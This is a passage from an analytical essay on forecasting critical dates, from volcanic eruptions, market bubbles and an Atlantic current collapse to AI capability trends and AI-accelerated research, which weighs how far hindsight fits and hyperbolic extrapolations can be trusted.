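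Most of the evidence for volcanoes also comes from hindsight. Voight and Cornelius (1991), in *Prospects for eruption prediction in near real-time*, showed how the method might have predicted two episodes of lava dome growth at Mount St Helens and two explosive eruptions at Redoubt in Alaska. Grasso and Zaliapin (2004), in *Predictability of volcano eruption*, complained that most studies described a single success and did not measure the method's reliability. *Point process models for quasi-periodic volcanic earthquakes* (2018) still describes the method as commonly used in retrospect.

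Chastin and Main (2003), in *Statistical analysis of daily seismic event rate as a precursor*, found that Voight's equation described the earthquakes between eruptions just as well as those before eruptions. A pattern that is equally common in both periods has a likelihood ratio of 1. The straight line of inverse rates still gave a forecast, but only a short-term one.

The largest recent collection has the same limitation. Qinghua Lei, a geologist, and Didier Sornette, whose fits to world history included similar waves, use the formula

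Ω(t) = A + {B + C cos[ω ln(t_c − t) − φ]} (t_c − t)^m

Ω is a quantity such as the distance a slope has moved, and the cosine adds waves that get shorter as the critical date approaches. With m between 0 and 1, the distance stays finite but the speed becomes infinite. *LPPLS*, a summary of their 2025 study, reports that this model fitted 109 past landslides, rockbursts, glacier breakoffs and eruptions significantly better than a curve without waves. All 109 ended in failure, so they cannot show how often the same waves appear on a slope that does not fail.

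*Primary creep encodes time to failure across laboratory and natural systems* (2026) links the time of failure to an earlier sign, the first phase of slow deformation, which comes before the final acceleration. *Understanding and forecasting sudden explosive eruptions* reports that clear unrest commonly precedes large explosive eruptions, but that many volcanoes with smaller eruptions show no signs that scientists can separate from background noise, sometimes even in hindsight.

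A forecast may be worth acting on even if most of its alarms are false. The Japanese volcano Ontake killed about 60 hikers in 2014. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* estimates that a short-term forecast could have reduced the losses by about 90 percent, with 40 false alarms. Closing a trail 40 times does much less harm than losing those lives. But a hiker who heard one of the alarms should still have thought an eruption unlikely, since only about one in 40 would have been real.

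### Two volcanoes with forecasts made in advance

Axial Seamount, a submarine volcano about 500 kilometers off Oregon, swells as magma flows in, and its last few eruptions seem to have begun at similar levels of swelling. Forecasters estimate the time left before an eruption by dividing the remaining swelling by the current rate. Seven months before the 2015 eruption, they used this pattern to correctly predict an eruption within a one-year window.

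Their later forecasts did much worse. In *Axial Seamount*, Chadwick, Nooner and colleagues (2021) forecast an eruption between 2022 and 2026. Chadwick and Nooner (2025) record what happened next in *Blog to chronicle eruption forecasts at Axial Seamount*, and Chadwick (2026) gives the latest revision to the forecast.

| Date of forecast | Expected eruption |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | 2022–2026 |
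| August 2023 | very uncertain, because swelling has almost stopped |
| June 2024 | 2025 or 2026 |
| July 2024 | before the end of 2025 |
| December 2025 | before the end of 2026 |

In July 2024, Chadwick wrote that all his forecasts since the 2015 eruption had been wrong. Science News' *An underwater volcano off Oregon didn't erupt in 2025 after all* reported that his next forecast failed too. When he replaced it, he admitted to "moving the goal posts again". The volcano had still not erupted by 28 October 2026.

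The main problem was the rate of swelling, which fell from more than 100 centimeters a year after the 2015 eruption to almost nothing in the summer of 2023, then recovered to about 25 a year. Chadwick and Nooner therefore distinguish the claim that Axial erupts at a repeatable level from the claim that it will reach that level by a given date, since the forecast date can be wrong even if the level is repeatable. But by October 2024 the volcano had essentially regained its 2015 level, and two years later it still had not erupted, so the level may be less repeatable than they hoped.

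Since November 2025, Lei, Sornette and colleagues have also been running a stricter test of Lei and Sornette's formula at Axial, described in *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment* (2025). They write a forecast about once a month and keep it secret, publishing only a digital fingerprint of the file, which would change if anyone altered a single character. They had issued twelve forecasts by November 2026 and will release all of them after the next eruption. They chose this procedure because they had previously applied their model to volcanoes only in retrospect, which leaves room for hindsight and for adjusting the model to fit.

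If the best fit has m above 1, Lei and colleagues conclude that no critical date is foreseeable, which is an improvement on a fit that always returns a year. But they plan to decide what counts as a successful forecast only after they open the files, which leaves some room for generous scoring. A dozen forecasts of the same eruption also test the method little more than one forecast would.

Forecasters have had far more practice at Kīlauea in Hawaii. The volcano's current eruption began in December 2024 and consists of short bursts of lava fountains separated by pauses of days or weeks. The United States Geological Survey had counted 49 bursts by 19 June 2026 (USGS, 2026). Johanson (2026), a geophysicist at the Survey's Hawaiian observatory, explains that the ground tilts inwards when lava leaves the magma chamber and outwards as the chamber refills. Fountains tend to start once the chamber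 has regained the magma it lost, so the observatory measures the refilling rate and calculates when that will happen.

In February 2025, for example, the observatory expected the next fountains between 4 and 6 March, and they began on 4 March. The travel site Beat of Hawaii checked the forecasts for ten completed episodes and found that nine began within the forecast window. This unofficial count overstates how accurate the first forecasts were, because the observatory had moved several of the windows before the fountains began. It usually moves a window because the refilling rate has changed, which is also why the Axial forecasts failed. At Kīlauea such a change puts the forecast off by days instead of years, and the next forecast can be tested soon afterward.

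Johanson expects the forecasts to stop working some day, probably because the volcano starts to behave differently. They predict when a familiar cycle will repeat, but nothing in the cycle shows when it will stop repeating.

### Sealed forecasts of market bubbles

The sealed forecasts at Axial follow a procedure that Sornette's group first used for financial markets. In their theory, rising prices attract buyers who imitate one another, which makes prices rise faster. They use the formula above, usually with the logarithm of the price as Ω. The critical date is the most likely time for the bubble to end, either in a crash or in a gentler change of trend.

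In *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2009), Sornette, Woodard and colleagues set out to test whether analysts can identify bubbles before they end and whether they can forecast the end better than chance. The group sealed three forecasts in November 2009 and added a fourth in December. *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Volume II (2010) covered seven bubbles and gave likely end dates for four. Volume III (2010) covered 27 and gave dates for 25.

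Sealing the forecasts prevents the group from publishing only its successes, but a hit rate means little unless we know how often guesses would succeed. The 2009 document said that chance performance "remains to be quantified". Suppose a bubble has a 30 percent chance of ending in any window of the length the group used. Guesses would then get seven or eight of 25 windows right on average, and a forecaster would need at least 12 hits for the probability of doing that well by luck to fall below 5 percent. With four windows, all four would have to be hits.

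Even this is too lenient, because it treats the bubbles as independent. One general fall in prices can end a dozen of them in the same month, so a forecaster would score a dozen hits or a dozen misses for being right or wrong about a single event.

The group also chose to test bubbles that could end within about six months. It left out the rarest and largest because reaching a reliable conclusion about them would take longer than an academic career. A predicted critical date for the whole of history is far harder still to test.

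*Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* tests a simpler market warning, a strong rise in the variability of prices. Variability rose before every known crash in the study, but it also rose strongly in seven periods that no crash followed. The study found no way to use the rise to predict when a crash would come. It also looked for slower recovery from small shocks, which many scientists expect near a threshold, and did not find it.

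### Why recovery slows near a threshold

A healthy lake clears soon after a storm washes fertilizer into it. It takes longer to clear if years of pollution have brought it close to the point where algae take over for good, and at that point it no longer recovers. Slower recovery may therefore be a sign that a system is approaching a critical transition, even if its average state has hardly changed.

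Let x be the distance from the normal state and λ the recovery rate per week. A share φ = e^(−λ) of any disturbance is still there a week later, when a new random shock with variance σ² arrives:

next x = φ · x + shock

autocorrelation = φ = e^(−λ)

variance = φ² · variance + σ², so variance = σ² / (1 − φ²)

Autocorrelation measures how closely each week's value resembles the last. As λ falls to zero, φ rises to 1, so successive values become almost identical and the variance grows without limit. If half of each disturbance remains after a week, the variance is 1.3σ². It rises to 5.3σ² if 90 percent remains, and to about 50σ² if 99 percent remains.

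Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed the early evidence in *Nature* in 2009. Their best cases included eight abrupt climate shifts in the distant past, which all followed a period of rising autocorrelation. These cases were suggestive, but scientists had chosen the records because they knew a shift had happened.

A field experiment by Stephen Carpenter and colleagues, published in 2011, avoided that problem. Over three years they gradually added predatory fish to a lake to overturn its food web, and they monitored a neighboring lake where they changed nothing. Warning signs appeared in the first lake more than a year before the change was complete. However, the researchers knew they were pushing the lake towards a threshold, which someone monitoring an ordinary lake usually wouldn't know.

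Later work has found both missed collapses and false alarms. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, built fairly simple ecological models that collapse without any warning from the usual indicators. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the signals although they have no critical transition. For real lakes, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*. The 2026 review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* recommends treating such signals as reasons to investigate further rather than as definitive predictors.

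### The prosecutor's fallacy

In 1968 the California Supreme Court reversed a conviction that had relied on a mathematics instructor's testimony. He had said that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the offender's description. The jury took this as the chance that the defendant was innocent. But among many millions of people, a few innocent ones may match too. Confusing the two probabilities is called the prosecutor's fallacy.

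Boettiger and Hastings argue in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) that research on past collapses can lead to a similar mistake. Some systems collapse because conditions slowly push them over a threshold, which the warning signs are meant to detect. Others collapse by chance while conditions stay the same. If scientists study only systems that collapsed, they may find apparent warning signs in the chance collapses too.

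To show this, Boettiger and Hastings simulated an animal population that normally returns to a stable size but dies out if it falls below a certain number. They held birth and death conditions constant, so nothing was pushing the population towards a threshold and there was nothing to warn about. Each run lasted 50,000 units of time, with a measurement every 50 units. In 266 runs the population collapsed by chance. (The paper gives the total number of runs as both 20,000 and 1,000. The larger figure fits its remark that about 1 percent of runs collapsed.)

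They then calculated whether variance and autocorrelation had risen over the 500 measurements before each collapse. Many of the 266 populations showed a much stronger rise than populations that survived under the same conditions.

A population can fall by chance from its normal size to a fatal one only through a rapid series of losses. Those losses make successive measurements more alike and increase the variance, just as slow recovery from disturbances would. A population that suffers half of such a series will usually recover, so a forecaster who raised the alarm at that point would usually be wrong. The successful forecasts look impressive only because the sample leaves out the populations that recovered.

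Boettiger and Hastings also fitted a more specific model, with a parameter for movement towards a threshold. The estimate of this parameter did not differ from zero in any of the 266 cases, so the model gave no false alarms. They warn that using this model can still lead to the fallacy. Observing many similar systems, including those that survive, is a more reliable remedy, and experimenters can do this in a laboratory or with whole lakes.

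The same criticism applies to the 109 geological failures and to the two volcanoes in the 1991 study. A good fit to a known failure is very little help in estimating how many alarms would be false. The patterns in these cases may still be real, since rock weakens before it breaks.

### A date for the collapse of an Atlantic current

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm water north near the surface and cold water back south at depth. It depends on salty water sinking in the North Atlantic. Meltwater from Greenland makes the surface water less salty and therefore lighter, which could stop the circulation.

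In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) tried to estimate when the collapse would occur. Direct measurements of the circulation began only in 2004, so they used sea surface temperatures since 1870 as a substitute. They found rising variance and autocorrelation, and extended the trend to the point where the circulation would no longer recover from disturbances. For the most common type of threshold, if conditions worsen steadily, the *square* of the recovery rate falls in a straight line to zero, so the procedure resembles extending 1/speed to predict when a slope will fail. In a preprint, they predicted "with high confidence" that the tipping would come as soon as 2057. The published version gave a 95 percent range of 2025 to 2095.

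That range depends on the model and the temperature record being right. In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data* (2024), Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues examined what happens if either is wrong. Conditions may not worsen at a steady rate, temperatures in one part of the ocean may not represent the circulation well, and the early records have gaps that scientists filled in different ways. When they repeated the calculation with different data, the dates ranged from 2050 to 8065. They accepted that a threshold may lie ahead, but argued that the historical record cannot show when the circulation will reach it.

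Other dated forecasts help less than they seem to. Panahi, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Machine-learning prediction of tipping with applications to the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, used a different method and got a window of 2040 to 2065, which they called consistent with the existing literature. But all such forecasts have to work from much the same short record of one ocean, so an error in that record would shift them together.

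Understanding the mechanism may be more useful than fitting another curve. In *New Physics-Based Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2023) slowly added fresh water to the Atlantic in a detailed climate model until its overturning circulation (the AMOC) collapsed. They found that the usual statistical warnings depended on which stretch of the simulation they analyzed, and proposed tracking how much fresh water the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic. From observations, they concluded that the real circulation is on its way to tipping, but their signal doesn't show when it will tip.

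Even an accurate date for the threshold might not be the date of the collapse. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) cites simulations in which the Atlantic overturning circulation collapsed up to 1,300 years after passing the threshold. *Global stability of the Atlantic overturning circulation* (2025) also describes long transitional periods under rising carbon dioxide. The 2026 assessment assigns low confidence to any timing, partly because ordinary slow fluctuations can produce the same statistical warnings. It assigns medium confidence to the finding that the risk of crossing a threshold grows more than proportionally with emissions. The models are still in dispute, and *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?* (2026) examines whether they represent the collapse correctly.

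### What the Kīlauea forecasters have and world history lacks

Among these forecasters, those at Kīlauea have the best record of predictions made in advance. They know roughly why the fountains start, their instruments track the refilling from day to day, and they have seen dozens of earlier episodes. At Axial the instruments are just as good and the mechanism is similar, but scientists have observed only three eruptions there, too few to show how much the rate of swelling could change. For the Atlantic, scientists have a plausible mechanism and about two decades of direct measurements, but they have not observed a collapse.

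The evidence for forecasting a break is weaker for world history than for the Atlantic. The early data are poor, economists disagree about the feedback behind past growth, and Hanson's series of growth modes contains only two transitions. We also have no second planet where the same curve might have ended without a break, so nobody can count false alarms as Boettiger and Hastings could by looking at the populations that survived.

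Learning is even harder when forecasts take decades to test. Forecasters at Kīlauea correct a wrong forecast within days, while von Foerster and his colleagues published theirs 66 years before its critical date. Testing ten forecasts of that length, one after another, would take about 660 years.

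## Forecasts of AI progress that run to a finite date

Forecasts about AI can be tested much sooner than forecasts about world history, because companies release new models every few months. Many of these forecasts rely on the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR pays experts to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then has an AI model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it.

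In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives a time horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The time horizon therefore doubled seven and a half times in 35 months, or once every 4.7 months.

### How shrinking doublings produce a date

If the time horizon doubles every 4.5 months, it grows exponentially and has no critical date. Now suppose that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, so that they take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on. In general, if the first doubling takes a time T and each later one takes a fraction r of the one before, all of them together take

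T + rT + r²T + ... = T / (1 − r)

With T at 4.5 months and r at 0.9, the critical date is 45 months away. That date depends heavily on r. It is 22.5 months away if r is 0.8 and 90 months away if r is 0.95, and there is no critical date if r is 1.

The table shows how long it would take to get from 12 hours to longer tasks, counting 2,000 hours as a working year.

| Task length | Constant doublings (months) | Shrinking doublings, r = 0.9 (months) |
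|---|---|---|
| One working week | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| One working month | 17 | 15 |
| One working year | 33 | 24 |
| 100 working years | 63 | 35 |
| Any length at all | never | 45 |

The two curves are practically the same for about the first half year. The dates they give for AI that can do a year-long project are only nine months apart. Only the last row requires each doubling to take less time than the one before.

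The formula does not contain the current time horizon. If AI could do only one-second tasks today but T and r were the same, the critical date would still be 45 months away. So the date depends only on how fast the horizon is growing and how that speed changes, both of which are much harder to measure than the horizon itself.

### The "AI 2027" model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and soon far surpasses people. The date is based on a model in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, which estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI system that can do the work of a leading company's best programmers faster and more cheaply.

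The model has two versions. One extends the time horizon to the length such a system would need. The other estimates when AI will reach the top of a test of research engineering and adds time for the gap between the test and real work. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, got a median date of 2027 from the first version and 2028 from the second.

In the first version of the model, Lifland gave a 45 percent chance that doubling times would shrink, even before counting any help from AI in research. In that case, each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before, so the critical date came from an assumption rather than from the data.

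A writer who goes by titotal published a long critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* quotes titotal's verdict that the code and its explanation were "pretty bad". *The practical value of flawed models* says that much of the critique concerns the lack of justification for the accelerating curve. Its author had already set the probability of that curve to about zero when trying out the code, but still thought that flawed models could be worth using.

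AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* admits some outright errors. Fixing these, and making other improvements that titotal and another critic had suggested, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 without any news about AI. The response argues that a model combined with intuition is still better than intuition alone. The revised 80 percent range, from 2026 to 2052, includes both the original date and the middle of the century.

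In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025). Users can choose how much easier or harder each successive doubling gets, so this part of the curve's shape is still an assumption.

In November 2026 the dates moved earlier again, after METR reported on AI research at Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director, wrote that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all" (quoted in Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz put the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and warned that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can change the date dramatically.

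One point on the 2025 curve is now old enough to check. In the comments on *tdko's Shortform* by tdo (2025), a reader noted that the accelerating line predicted that AI would complete 4-hour tasks 80 percent of the time by the end of 2025. GPT-5, released that August, had reached only 25 minutes, which the reader took as strong evidence against the accelerating model. But according to Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Claude Mythos Preview reached 4 hours in early 2026, so the line was wrong only by months. The forecast was fairly good, but it does not confirm the critical date, because a fast exponential could pass through the same point.

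People who trusted the older, slower exponential also did poorly. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by someone who works at METR, reports that the pace from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and that a month-old forecast was already much too conservative. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks were too short to reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

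### What an infinite time horizon would mean

AI 2027 argues that if AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, the time horizon must reach infinity at a finite date. A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog called such curves "unphysical".

A time horizon, unlike a population, can be infinite without anything physical being infinite. Suppose an AI has a 1 percent chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of a task. Its chance of completing an n-hour task is 0.99 to the power of n, which falls to one half at 69 hours. If it makes half as many fatal mistakes, the horizon doubles to 138 hours. If it makes none, its success rate no longer falls with length, and the horizon is infinite.

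We still can't infer from this when fatal mistakes will disappear, or whether they ever will. They could become half as common every 4.5 months without ever disappearing, which would make the horizon grow exponentially. If they do disappear, it could be in 2029 or in 2090, and the horizon's doubling time could stay constant until shortly before then.

*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, gives a reason to expect the length of tasks AIs can complete to double faster and faster. An AI that can notice its mistakes and recover from them can keep working on a task of any length, so beyond some point each doubling should be easier than the last. Redwood thinks this is already happening for large programming tasks whose results are easy to check. The argument is plausible for those tasks, but weaker where mistakes are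 hard to notice.

### Constant or shrinking doubling times?

For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential fits the growth in time horizons much better than a hyperbola, with a doubling time of about seven months. When METR (2026) combined results from a larger set of tasks with its older estimates, the doubling time for the whole period stayed the same, but the horizon of models released since 2023 had doubled about every 4.3 months. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had already noticed the doubling time fall from 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

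Lee's figures show how much depends on where one starts.

| Models compared | Time horizons | Months between releases | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 30 seconds to 4 minutes | 4 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 to o1 | 4 to 40 minutes | 21 | 6.3 |
| o1 to GPT-5 | 40 minutes to 3 hours | 8 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 to 12 hours | 6 | 3.0 |

The doubling times shrink steadily from GPT-4 onward, but the first row doesn't fit this pattern. The last row is also very uncertain. METR's 95 percent range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the doubling time since GPT-5 could be from about 1.3 to 8 months.

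A curve with r at 0.9 fits the models since GPT-4 quite well. Its doubling time falls from 6.4 months in 2023 to 2.9 months in early 2026. Extended backwards, however, the curve implies that the seven doublings between GPT-2, which had a horizon of about two seconds in 2019, and GPT-4 should have taken almost six years, when they took about four. A single hyperbola therefore does not fit the whole record. The doubling time may have started to shrink only recently, as we would expect from Redwood's argument, or growth may have moved once from a slower exponential to a faster one.

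The personal blog *AGI Progress Journal* extrapolated from the latest jump. Claude Opus 4.6 came out only 56 days after the model before it, which gave a doubling time of 49 days. Using an accelerating curve, the blog calculated that AI would do 60-hour tasks by July 2026. That month has passed, but the forecast could not have been checked with the tasks METR had at the time.

The choice of unit is another problem, because ability, unlike population, has no natural unit, and changing the unit can add a critical date to a curve or remove one. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Measured by task length, a model whose underlying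 ability improved at a constant rate would seem to speed up as it entered the easy stretch and slow down as it left.

Errors in the human times matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time. The analysis could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger experts, which would affect the doubling time.

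*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's newest measurements, which include much longer tasks. The trend on tasks with checkable results is still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So constant doubling times, shorter than those before 2023, fit the data at least as well as shrinking ones. The data are too noisy to rule out an r of 0.9, and certainly too noisy to predict when the trend would reach infinity.

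### Work outside the test

METR's update also includes tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. But they rated newer models "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Naam compares the test results with records from inside AI companies. On real research work, AI succeeded 80 percent of the time at tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's scale were 33 and 41 times as long. If that gap stayed the same, it would only delay the forecasts by about two years at the recent pace, since a factor of 40 is a little over five doublings. But Naam finds the gap is growing, which would mean progress is slower on real work than on the tests.

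Progress on real work is still fast by OpenAI's own account. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The models did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could do at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Two dates are not enough to tell whether doubling times are shrinking.

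### Scores with a ceiling

A test score that cannot exceed 100 percent cannot have a vertical asymptote. For example, the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, was about 5 percent when the test came out in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The score had doubled more than four times in 14 months, but it cannot double again because of the 100 percent limit.

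A hyperbola fitted to the rising scores would reach infinity on a finite date. The scores have to level off before then because they can't exceed 100 percent, whether or not AI keeps improving. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that researchers then have to make a harder test, whose scores they can't compare with the old ones. METR's time horizon is meant to put easy and hard tasks on one scale.

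Converting the score into odds, the ratio of solved to unsolved problems, removes the ceiling. On FrontierMath the odds rose from 1:19 to about 41:1. They would become infinite if a model solved every problem, but that would mean only a perfect score on a finite list. An infinite time horizon would arise similarly, because METR calculates time horizons from success rates, which also cannot exceed 100 percent.

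### Pedersen's Tuesday

Cam Pedersen's fits to five AI measures in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* are a good demonstration of how a fit can produce a date. For each measure, Pedersen used the curve

y = k / (t_c − t) + c

where k and c are constants. If t_c is very far in the future and k is very large, this curve is almost a straight line over the years with data. When Pedersen looked for the date with the smallest total error across all five measures, the best date was therefore always the latest one the search allowed.

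Pedersen fitted each measure separately and accepted a date only if both earlier and later dates fitted worse. Only the count of "emergent" papers met this condition, and it gave a Tuesday in 2034. A reader later found three wrong scores in the data for MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Correcting them did not change the date, because MMLU had no influence on it.

The separate fits are an improvement, but they do not show that the paper count is hyperbolic, because they compare hyperbolas with a straight line, and an exponential also curves upward. For the formula above, the second derivative divided by the first is 2 / (t_c − t), while for an exponential with growth rate b it is b. The hyperbola that best fits an exponential therefore has its critical date roughly 2/b years after the middle of the data. If the number of papers doubled every two years, b would be 0.35, and the fit would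 give a date about six years after the middle. With more years of data, the middle would move later, and so would the date.

Pedersen concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while people's excitement about them accelerates. The excitement may be accelerating, but the data do not support a constant rate of improvement. MMLU scores have a ceiling, and the share of code written with an AI assistant has only two data points. Pedersen also fitted the logarithm of the number of tokens (pieces of text) that a dollar buys, so a straight line means exponential growth.

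### AI that does AI research

None of these fits includes a cause for hyperbolic growth. AI that does AI research could be such a cause. As Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it, a better model does more of the research, so the next model arrives sooner and does even more. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

Whether this leads to a critical date depends on the returns to research. Suppose that each time AI capability doubles, research effort rises by a factor e, because better AI does more research. The amount of work needed for the next doubling rises by a factor h, because the easy discoveries are gone. Each doubling then takes

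r = h / e

times as long as the one before. If h is smaller than e, the doublings shrink and there is a critical date. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If h is larger, each doubling takes longer than the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| Rise in effort (e) | Rise in work needed (h) | r | Critical date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 | after 10 years |
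| 2 | 2 | 1 | none |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 | none |
| 1.41 | 1.8 | 1.27 | none |

The last row shows how a shortage of computing power could affect the forecast. Suppose research depends equally on researchers and on computers for experiments. If the number of AI researchers doubles but the number of computers stays the same, effort rises by a factor of only 1.41, the square root of 2. That is enough to remove the critical date from a loop that had one. Companies can buy more computers, but the factories that make them and the power plants that run them take time to build.

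Even with r below 1, the formula eventually fails because, like the population formula, it has no minimum time between generations, while training a new model takes at least some weeks. If each generation can also improve on the last only by a limited factor, growth can become extremely fast but never infinite.

The best evidence on this loop comes from METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI was responsible for most of the speed-up and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs explain much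 of the speed-up.

The public cannot settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR saw no strong diminishing returns or bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the analysis of bottlenecks was also redacted.

Anthropic made about two years of progress in one year. If the next two years' worth took six months, the two years' worth after that took three months, and so on, all further progress would fit into a single year. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. The series above assumes that every step takes half as long as the one before (an r of 0.5). One change of pace can't show that, because the data would look the same if progress had doubled in speed once and then stayed at the new speed.

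Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. If that were accurate, and progress was only 1.9 times as fast, each doubling of productivity would have raised the pace of progress by about 20 percent, which would suggest a bottleneck somewhere. However, people may overestimate how much AI helps them, and recent productivity gains may not have shown up in the scores yet.

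In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If AI does a share s of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, research goes 1 / (1 − s) times as fast, which grows without limit as s approaches 100 percent. Research would go 1.35 times as fast at 26 percent, 10 times at 90 percent and 100 times at 99 percent. Because the last few percent affect speed the most, a rapid rise from 1 to 26 percent is weak evidence of when the research might run without people.

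In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take automated AI research seriously, but they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones.

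Anthropic's estimate does not contradict them, because it concerns work inside one company and they are writing about society. Even if AI capability had a critical date, hospitals and courts might take decades to change. But the chasm could also limit the loop. If people still have to do 10 percent of research at their own speed because it is open-ended, AI can make research at most ten times as fast.

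### A jump in solved mathematics problems

In mathematics, AI has already produced a sudden break in a trend. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the blogger djbinder, counts solutions to the 100 most-discussed open problems. In the six months before the post, during a wave of AI results, 32 were solved, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a year was four. In October, OpenAI released solutions to, or progress on, 372 of about 4,000 problems it had given its AI agents, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

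Alberto (2026), in *The Month AI Conquered Math*, recalls that in January the mathematician Daniel Litt judged AI to be at about the level of a contest problem. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture Paul Erdős proposed in 1946. Litt was describing the models of the time, not making a forecast, but his description was out of date within four months. Even a close observer in January could have missed how near this result was.

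The break is clear from the count without fitting a curve, but the count does not give a critical date for any future event. At the recent pace, the other 68 problems would all be solved in about a year, after which the number solved per year would have to fall to zero.

The jump does not even show that AI's mathematical ability was accelerating. Suppose ability starts at zero and rises by one point every month, and a third of the problems require between 50 and 56 points while the rest require more. AI would solve none of the problems for more than four years and then a third of them within six months, even though its ability grew at a constant rate.

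## How a forecaster should update on a claim that a break is near

A forecaster who hears that a break is near should first ask how often people make this claim when no break follows. If they make it just as often then as when a break does follow, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the claim is no evidence of a break.

### How common the claim is

In April 2022, Pew Research Center surveyed 10,156 American adults, and 39 percent said they believed "we are living in the end times". Even among people with no religion, the share was 23 percent. But only one in ten of those surveyed thought Jesus would definitely or probably return during their lifetime.

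UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* describes a newer survey by Matthew Billet and colleagues, in which nearly a third of 1,409 Americans said the world would end before they died.

Nobody ran such polls in earlier centuries, so we can't calculate how often past generations were wrong about this. But if a third of the population holds a belief, someone will always be announcing it. The news that *somebody* expects a break therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and a forecaster learns more from a source that rarely predicts one.

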